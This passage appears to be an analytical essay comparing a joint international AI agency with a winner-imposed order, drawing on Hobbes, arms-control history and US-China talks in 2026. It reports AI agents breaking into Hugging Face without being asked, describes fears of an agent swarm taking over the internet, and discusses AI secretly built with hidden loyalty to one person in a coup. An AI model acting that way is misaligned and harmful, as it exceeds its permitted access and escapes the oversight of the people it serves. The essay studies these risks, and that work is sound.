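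The limits also do little about existing models. Companies have found that some models solve harder problems, without extra training, if they do more calculation while answering. Scher and colleagues say that if someone had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much AI research, governments would have to control its use too, which would need more intrusive inspection.

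### The case against an atomic agency for AI

Vaynman and Volpe think better instruments alone would not solve the problem. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces, but AI inspectors might see algorithms and data that a country uses in both its economy and its weapons. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart, and governments would refuse it to protect their secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and conclude that proposals for an atomic agency for AI are "fundamentally flawed".

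This is a strong argument against any agreement that permits civilian AI while restricting military AI. It is weaker against a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would mainly need to know how many operations the chips have performed, not what the model is for. By setting such a limit, the draft treaty avoids part of the dead zone, but both sides would have to give up civilian benefits too. Inspectors who spend months in a data centre might also still learn things its owner wants to hide.

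Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI systems recognisable instead of trying to control AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military AI to carry hidden digital marks or run on distinct hardware. Governments have made weapons easier to recognise before, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles to hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground.

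Companies might join the cartel to sell to governments and avoid losing markets. American chemical companies risked losing $600 million a year if left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The cartel would not slow AI development, but it could help governments check promises about weapons, as long as none of them found it worthwhile to leave the marks off.

### What companies promised and what the law requires

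In 2026, AI companies made several promises that required no new agency. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported.

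Altman's pledge resembles the case in Hobbes's reply to the Foole, since Anthropic's commitment came first. OpenAI could still let the promise lapse, but other companies would then have less reason to join it in anything more demanding. If the evaluators can publish their findings, they may also give each company better evidence about the other. They could be a useful early step, but they do not coordinate the pace, which is the demanding part of Amodei's plan.

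On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. A company that broke it might lose some trust, but competitors that kept it would have no guarantee that the others did too.

A company cannot release itself from Illinois's SB 315 or the European Union's AI Act by changing its mind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, including by fining their developers. The Commission is also a joint enforcer that states created by agreement, but those states already shared courts and a market, and were not one another's main rivals in AI. The Act also excludes military uses, so it does little about the competition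 that a joint AI agency would have to restrain.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most direct step towards an arrangement between the two leading powers came on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. In Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry says it respects the American wording.

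The announcements left most practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

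In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. One likely reason for a notification is an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. This is realistic, since nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

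A working channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It requires little of either government, because reporting an accident doesn't oblige them to slow down AI development. Both superpowers could accept the atomic agency of 1957 for a similar reason, since it didn't restrict their own weapons. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said in a panel discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results may be close to the most that the present relationship allows.

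The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the two governments had agreed not to start a major military operation unless a person was involved, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi and then-President Joe Biden had made a narrower promise in 2024 about control of nuclear weapons.

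This promise requires restraint, but it is very hard to rely on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Neither government has defined a major operation or explained how much a human has to do to count as involved. A foreign inspector could hardly tell from outside whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

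The promise might hold anyway if both armies prefer to keep people in charge. They probably do in peacetime, when neither wants a computer to start a war. But in a crisis, the faster side might gain an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to depend on its recommendations. The two armies may therefore be in an assurance game until fighting seems likely, and then in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

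Meanwhile the race continued, and on 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the meeting and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, he sees a very large reward for cheating, so an agreement would need very good inspection. At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out a joint agency for now.

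The chip restrictions could make a later agreement harder to verify and enforce. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy and was trying to build its own supply. Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would make chips harder to track and give the two countries less reason to negotiate. A threat to cut off chips also stops working once the other side no longer depends on them.

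### Whether great powers could enforce an agreement on each other

However much inspection improves, sceptics can still deny that a joint agency could be a sovereign. The agency would need more force than the United States or China to make either obey, and those two countries are the ones best able to supply that force. Each would have to fund a power that might later act against it. The agency could not coerce them if they kept control of its forces, but if they gave up that control, they would have to trust whoever received it, because nobody could stop the recipient from abusing it.

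Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons strengthens the sceptics' case. If a country with advanced AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state, an international agency could not either. The agency could fine such a state or announce that it had cheated, but could not enter its data centres by force. Hobbes's sovereign can frighten any single subject, whereas an AI agency could frighten most governments but probably not the two whose compliance matters most.

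The best reply is that a few great powers may not need a sovereign for this purpose. Each can enforce an agreement by ending its own restraint if another party cheats, as in the inspection example. With only two parties, second-order free riding (leaving others to punish cheaters) hardly arises, because the victim has an obvious reason to respond. A joint agency would then supply information that both sides accept and leave the response to governments.

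The United States and the Soviet Union made such an arrangement in 1987, in a treaty that banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Each let the other's inspectors in, and together they destroyed 2,692 missiles without any authority above them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for how their coalition would govern itself.

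That success came in favourable conditions. Inspectors could count the missiles, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have given either country control of the other. With advanced AI, inspectors might not be able to count the systems, and a few hidden ones might be enough to give one country control of the other.

The threat to resume racing may also be hard to believe. A government that agreed to stop because it thought the race might kill everyone may hesitate to start again just to punish a rival, and the rival may count on this. Brundage therefore recommends responses with clear triggers, ranging from trade restrictions to, in extreme cases, military threats. Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe, but they may not deter a government that expects to win everything.

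Mutual enforcement also leaves out the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore deny chips to countries that stayed out and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. The two leading powers could each enforce the agreement against the other, but smaller countries would mostly have to accept the rules or face the power of both, which is closer to a commonwealth by acquisition.

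## One winner imposing order

Under the draft treaty, smaller countries would have to accept rules that the United States and China had agreed on. A single power might instead try to impose its own rules on everyone, including the other great power. A winner-imposed order is a set of rules for AI that one developer, state or coalition makes and enforces after getting ahead of the others. It is the AI counterpart of Hobbes's commonwealth by acquisition.

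### From the singleton to the coalition

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top. He says that a singleton could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could therefore begin by agreement, but Bostrom thinks one might also arise if a single group gained a decisive lead in AI, since it could use its better technology to stop others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete domination of the world.

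Bostrom wants a good singleton partly because it could end dangerous arms races. If it turned bad, though, nobody outside it could correct it. A badly run country may lose people to its neighbours, learn from them or be conquered by them, but a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom adds that good enough surveillance could keep it in power forever.

Political proposals are usually more modest. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggested an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer them a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. As more countries accepted, even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off taking the same bargain. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* says that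 others privately call the strategy "hegemony".

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* kept most of this plan in June 2026. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Democracies would start the coalition, and less like-minded countries could join later if they met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Three months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress. He still wanted to restrict China's access to chips, and did not want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

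### Why a winner looks easier than a treaty

A winner would have the advantages of Hobbes's conqueror. It would hold its chips and weapons before anyone else promised anything, each country could accept its terms separately, and nobody would have to choose between candidates. The winner could also immediately stop supplying chips to any country that refused.

The winner could enforce order without persuading others to help pay for it. It would already have built data centres, intelligence agencies and armed forces for its own purposes, and it would have a strong interest in using them to keep its position. Second-order free riding, in which each party leaves enforcement to the others, matters much less when one party gains enough from enforcement to pay for all of it.

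A coalition would have to divide these costs, but most of its founders already share alliances, trade agreements and intelligence. Like a conqueror's first followers, they would start with some practice in acting together, an advantage that the United States and China lack.

Some supporters add that somebody will set the rules anyway. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. This is a reason to prefer one winner to another, but it does not show that anyone can win or that trying would be safe.

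### How far ahead the leaders are

No single company has a clear lead over all the others. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology writer Alberto describes a frontier dominated by two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects others to find it hard to catch up with them.

The gap between countries looks wider in computing capacity than in model capability. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article that gives no source for its figures, says the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Yet ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is only six or seven months behind. That estimated gap is about a fifth of the three-year lead that Amodei compares to marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen.

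Whether seven months is a little or a lot depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that the amount of useful work each side gets from its AI doubles at a steady rate, and that the follower always reaches the leader's level seven months later. If the doubling time is *T* months, the leader gets 2^(7/*T*) times as much work as the follower at any moment:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
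| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

So a lead of the same length can become decisive if progress becomes fast enough. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. He does not claim anything close to the example's doubling every month, and the example also assumes that the follower gains nothing from copying the leader.

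Chinese AI companies gain a lot from following American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save effort. They can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proven and read published research. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be thirteen or fourteen months behind. A spy who copied a finished model could also wipe out most of a lead overnight.

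An American company that wanted a decisive lead would therefore have a reason to keep its best models to itself. Chinese companies would have less to copy, but the Chinese government would also know less about how far ahead the Americans were. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly public because companies want to sell them. They think the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and a leader will be too unsure of its advantage to attempt anything drastic. Their argument would be much weaker if companies stopped releasing their best systems.

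### What a lead could force on others

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a leading model's small advantage becomes military domination, when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. James Fearon makes this objection in more detail in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions, often made by people who disagree. He expects delays between the idea and its use, during which a rival can respond.

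Against a country with nuclear weapons, the leader would have to destroy all of them at once or stop every one that survived. Fearon doubts that AI could make either reliable. Suppose a rival has 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even at 99.9%, the attacker has nearly a one-in-five chance of missing at least one. The attacker also cannot test the operation beforehand, and the defender can add decoys, hide more weapons or smuggle some into the attacker's own cities.

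Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. With nuclear weapons, it becomes more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous even for the United States.

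Nuclear weapons restore something like the equality in Hobbes's state of nature, where even the weakest can kill the strongest. A victor who says "obey or die" has much less leverage over someone who can kill him in return. Like a joint agency, a winner in AI might be able to coerce most countries, but probably not the rival whose AI projects worried it most.

Fearon admits one exception, an AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, though he finds the idea fanciful. He adds that if AI did give its owner godlike power, it would make little sense even for the winner's own citizens to race for it, because no institution would be secure enough for them to trust their leaders with it. The argument for racing requires an AI that is powerful enough to subdue other states but that the winner's courts and voters can still control.

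### Whether rivals would wait

Even if conquest would fail, a government that expected it to succeed might not wait to find out. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this the centre of their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that controlled superintelligence could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of one could endanger them all.
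2. AI projects are hard to protect. Spies can get inside them, hackers can damage a model during training, and missiles can hit data centres.
3. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would therefore sabotage the project first.
4. Every state knows this, so none should make an open bid for dominance.

They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace if governments preserved their ability to sabotage one another, made clear what would provoke an attack and kept data centres away from cities. If they are right, conquest could not produce a sovereign, because rivals would cripple the frontrunner before it won.

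An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power retaliates after it detects an attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival has done anything to it, based on a guess about the rival's progress. Karl Mueller, also in the RAND volume, expects outsiders to have trouble tracking this progress precisely. A government could attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one until it is too late.

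Sabotage may not work, either. The American AI industry is large and spread among several private companies, so a few strikes would not cripple it. Mueller notes that the industry's size would also make it hard to keep it vulnerable in order to reassure China, even if the companies were willing. If sabotage succeeds, the victim may retaliate. A threat to damage the attacker's AI industry in return might not deter a country that was losing the race, since it would accept losing its own weaker industry if the leader lost its industry too.

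Suppose the lagging state values its present position at 100 and expects only 20 if its rival wins. An attack would lower its payoff by 30 whatever the outcome and would have an even chance of stopping the rival. If *p* is the probability that the rival wins when left alone, waiting is worth 100 − 80*p*. Attacking is worth 70 − 40*p*, because it halves the rival's chance of winning. So attacking is better when *p* is above 3/4.

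Now suppose the winner would treat the loser well enough to leave it with 60. Waiting is then worth 100 − 40*p* and attacking is worth 70 − 20*p*, so waiting is better whatever *p* is. The rival therefore has no reason to attack if it believes the winner would treat it this well.

But it is hard to make rivals believe a promise of restraint. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that a declining state may fight now because a rising one cannot bind itself to be moderate later. The bigger the winner's eventual advantage, the less anyone could do if it broke its word. Hobbes's defeated enemy could accept a doubtful promise because his only alternative was death, but a rival that has not yet lost can still fight. It may therefore start a war to avoid being conquered, even if the conquest was meant to bring peace.

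The leader, too, may have a motive to attack. Mueller mentions that a state that had already built very advanced AI might strike others to preserve its advantage. A group with Bostrom's decisive lead would likewise have to keep others from catching up, or it would soon stop being a singleton.

All this makes sabotage possible but not inevitable. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach each milestone first and then put the technology to better use. In that case, wrecking American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to copy. He also notes that leaders seldom start major wars, because the likely losses are so obvious. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can escalate. He cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a reminder that a government desperate about its future may start a war it is likely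 to lose.

Since the danger depends so much on what governments believe, Mueller advises the leading side not to exaggerate what AI will do for it. President Trump has not followed this advice. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he was already making his remark about winning in September, two months before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese commentary has been just as suspicious. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan to slow AI as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", even though the plan's last step was cooperation with governments such as China's.

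Two other contributors to the RAND volume disagree about how fast the race should be. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals have achieved, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that a fast race makes everyone cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and a country trying to win outright has little reason to be open.

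### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Conquerors have always needed people to carry out their orders, which is why Hume thought that even a tyrant had to win over his own soldiers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this need. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state or company could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are "singularly loyal" to one person.
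- Someone could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody, and later copies could inherit it.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, and use them to plan a seizure of power that nobody else could match.

The soldiers in Kavka's model obey because they expect one another to obey. Machines that obey unconditionally would not depend on that expectation, and they would not desert after a defeat or refuse to fire on a crowd. Amodei similarly argues that drones could follow unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to reject.

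This would make conquest easier but surrender more dangerous. People who submit to an ordinary conqueror are partly protected because he depends on others. His officers may refuse to carry out a massacre, and he needs his subjects to work and pay taxes. A winner whose machines did both the fighting and the work would be more like Olson's ruler with a gold mine. Such a winner might still be generous, but its subjects would have little reason to count on that. Rivals who foresaw this would have a stronger reason to attack beforehand.

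Amodei wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and he would ban their use at home. These rules would mainly protect the winner's own citizens, because he accepts that democracies may need such weapons against foreign adversaries, and foreigners could not vote in the elections or appoint the judges that restrained the weapons. The magazine Current Affairs objects that his "entente" divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while giving more power to an American military that had just invaded another country.

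Human followers will probably remain necessary for some time. People still have to run the power stations and chip factories, and armies do not yet have enough capable robots to replace their soldiers. But a small group could seize power long before AI did every job if it controlled the systems everyone else had come to depend on.

The winner's AI systems might also disobey. Nobody had asked the agents that broke into Hugging Face to attack it, and Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Bauschard thinks it is contradictory to worry about this while hoping for an overwhelming American lead. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies. A conqueror knows that even unreliable soldiers want pay and safety, but the winner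 may not know what its AI systems want, or whether they want anything.

### The two routes compared

| | Joint AI agency | Winner-imposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because rivals must first agree on terms and inspections | Fast once somebody has a decisive lead, which may never happen |
| Risk of war | Depends mainly on how governments respond to suspected cheating | Probably highest just before somebody wins |
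| Who is bound | The members, though the great powers may escape penalties | Most other countries, but not the winner and perhaps not its nuclear rivals |
| Removing the enforcer | Members can withdraw their money and inspectors | Only people inside the winning state or company could do it, if anyone could |

The advantage in speed is smaller than it seems, because the winner's rules would begin only after the race had ended. If the main danger is that competitors build something they can't control, the most dangerous period would go unregulated. A joint agency could start limited inspections during the race. The case for a single winner is stronger if a catastrophe is likely only later, when many countries and small groups have powerful AI, because an early winner could then prevent a great deal of harm.

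People will also disagree about whether an enforcer should be removable. Hobbes thought that subjects who could dismiss their sovereign would soon be back at war, and a treaty that either side can leave has the same weakness. But Hobbes's sovereigns had neighbours and mortal soldiers, so a terrible one could not last indefinitely. Bostrom's warning about a permanent bad singleton applies much more to a winner with obedient machines than to any king. A civil war inside one country also does less harm than an error that nobody anywhere can reverse, so Hobbes's argument for putting up with a bad ruler doesn't easily extend to the whole world.

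### A coalition that others join later

A leading group could create an agency and admit others on conditions, which is a middle course between a treaty of equals and outright conquest. The coalition Amodei describes is the clearest example. Like the American constitution of 1787, it could take effect before everyone had joined, so holdouts could not veto it as they did in many groups in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment.

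But the coalition would not be a sovereign, because each member would keep full authority over itself. The coalition could discipline small members by cutting off their chips, but the other members could threaten the United States, the strongest member, with little more than leaving, and they would depend on it for most of their computing power. The United States would therefore remain in a state of nature with everyone else.

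Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a closed group would struggle to achieve either verification or legitimacy. A pathogen designed with the help of AI can cross the coalition's borders, whichever governments belong to it. Chip restrictions may slow outsiders down, but the coalition would still need China's consent to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and China would want something in return.

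The membership might itself reassure China a little. Mueller thinks even a group without China could do so if American allies seemed likely to restrain the United States. The allies could restrain it only if they had something it needed, such as chipmaking equipment, or votes it could not ignore.

Others would use the lead as a bargaining tool. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Like Russell's 1946 proposal, this relies on pressure to bring the weaker side in. Russell's proposal was weakest on whether the stronger side could be trusted to accept limits once the threat had worked, and Salib addresses this by insisting that the deal bind both sides.

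IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to prepare verification methods and develop guidelines with China through the two countries' official AI dialogue. The same proposals, as summarised in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, include extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. These aims conflict because a longer lead, while giving the United States more room to slow down, also gives China more reason to fear the result and the United States less reason to share control.

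A country with a lead can slow down for a while without any agreement. If the United States cut its pace by half while China kept its own, a seven-month lead would last fourteen months. It might last longer, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies and still stay ahead. Slowing down would give it time to negotiate, though that time would run out if China kept going.

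Any mixed plan has to specify when the leader will hand over some of its power. A promise to do so after victory would have little credibility, since nobody could then enforce it. The leader would be easier to believe if it let inspectors into its own data centres first and gave new members real votes as they joined, while its rivals could still retaliate if it stopped.

The offer will also last only until one power is certain of winning the race, since that power would then have no reason to accept it. While each power might still lose, both can gain by settling the outcome beforehand, much as the two Englishmen gained by tossing a coin between Charles and Oliver. Bostrom notes that a singleton created in advance could share its benefits more fairly than one that emerged from one side's victory.
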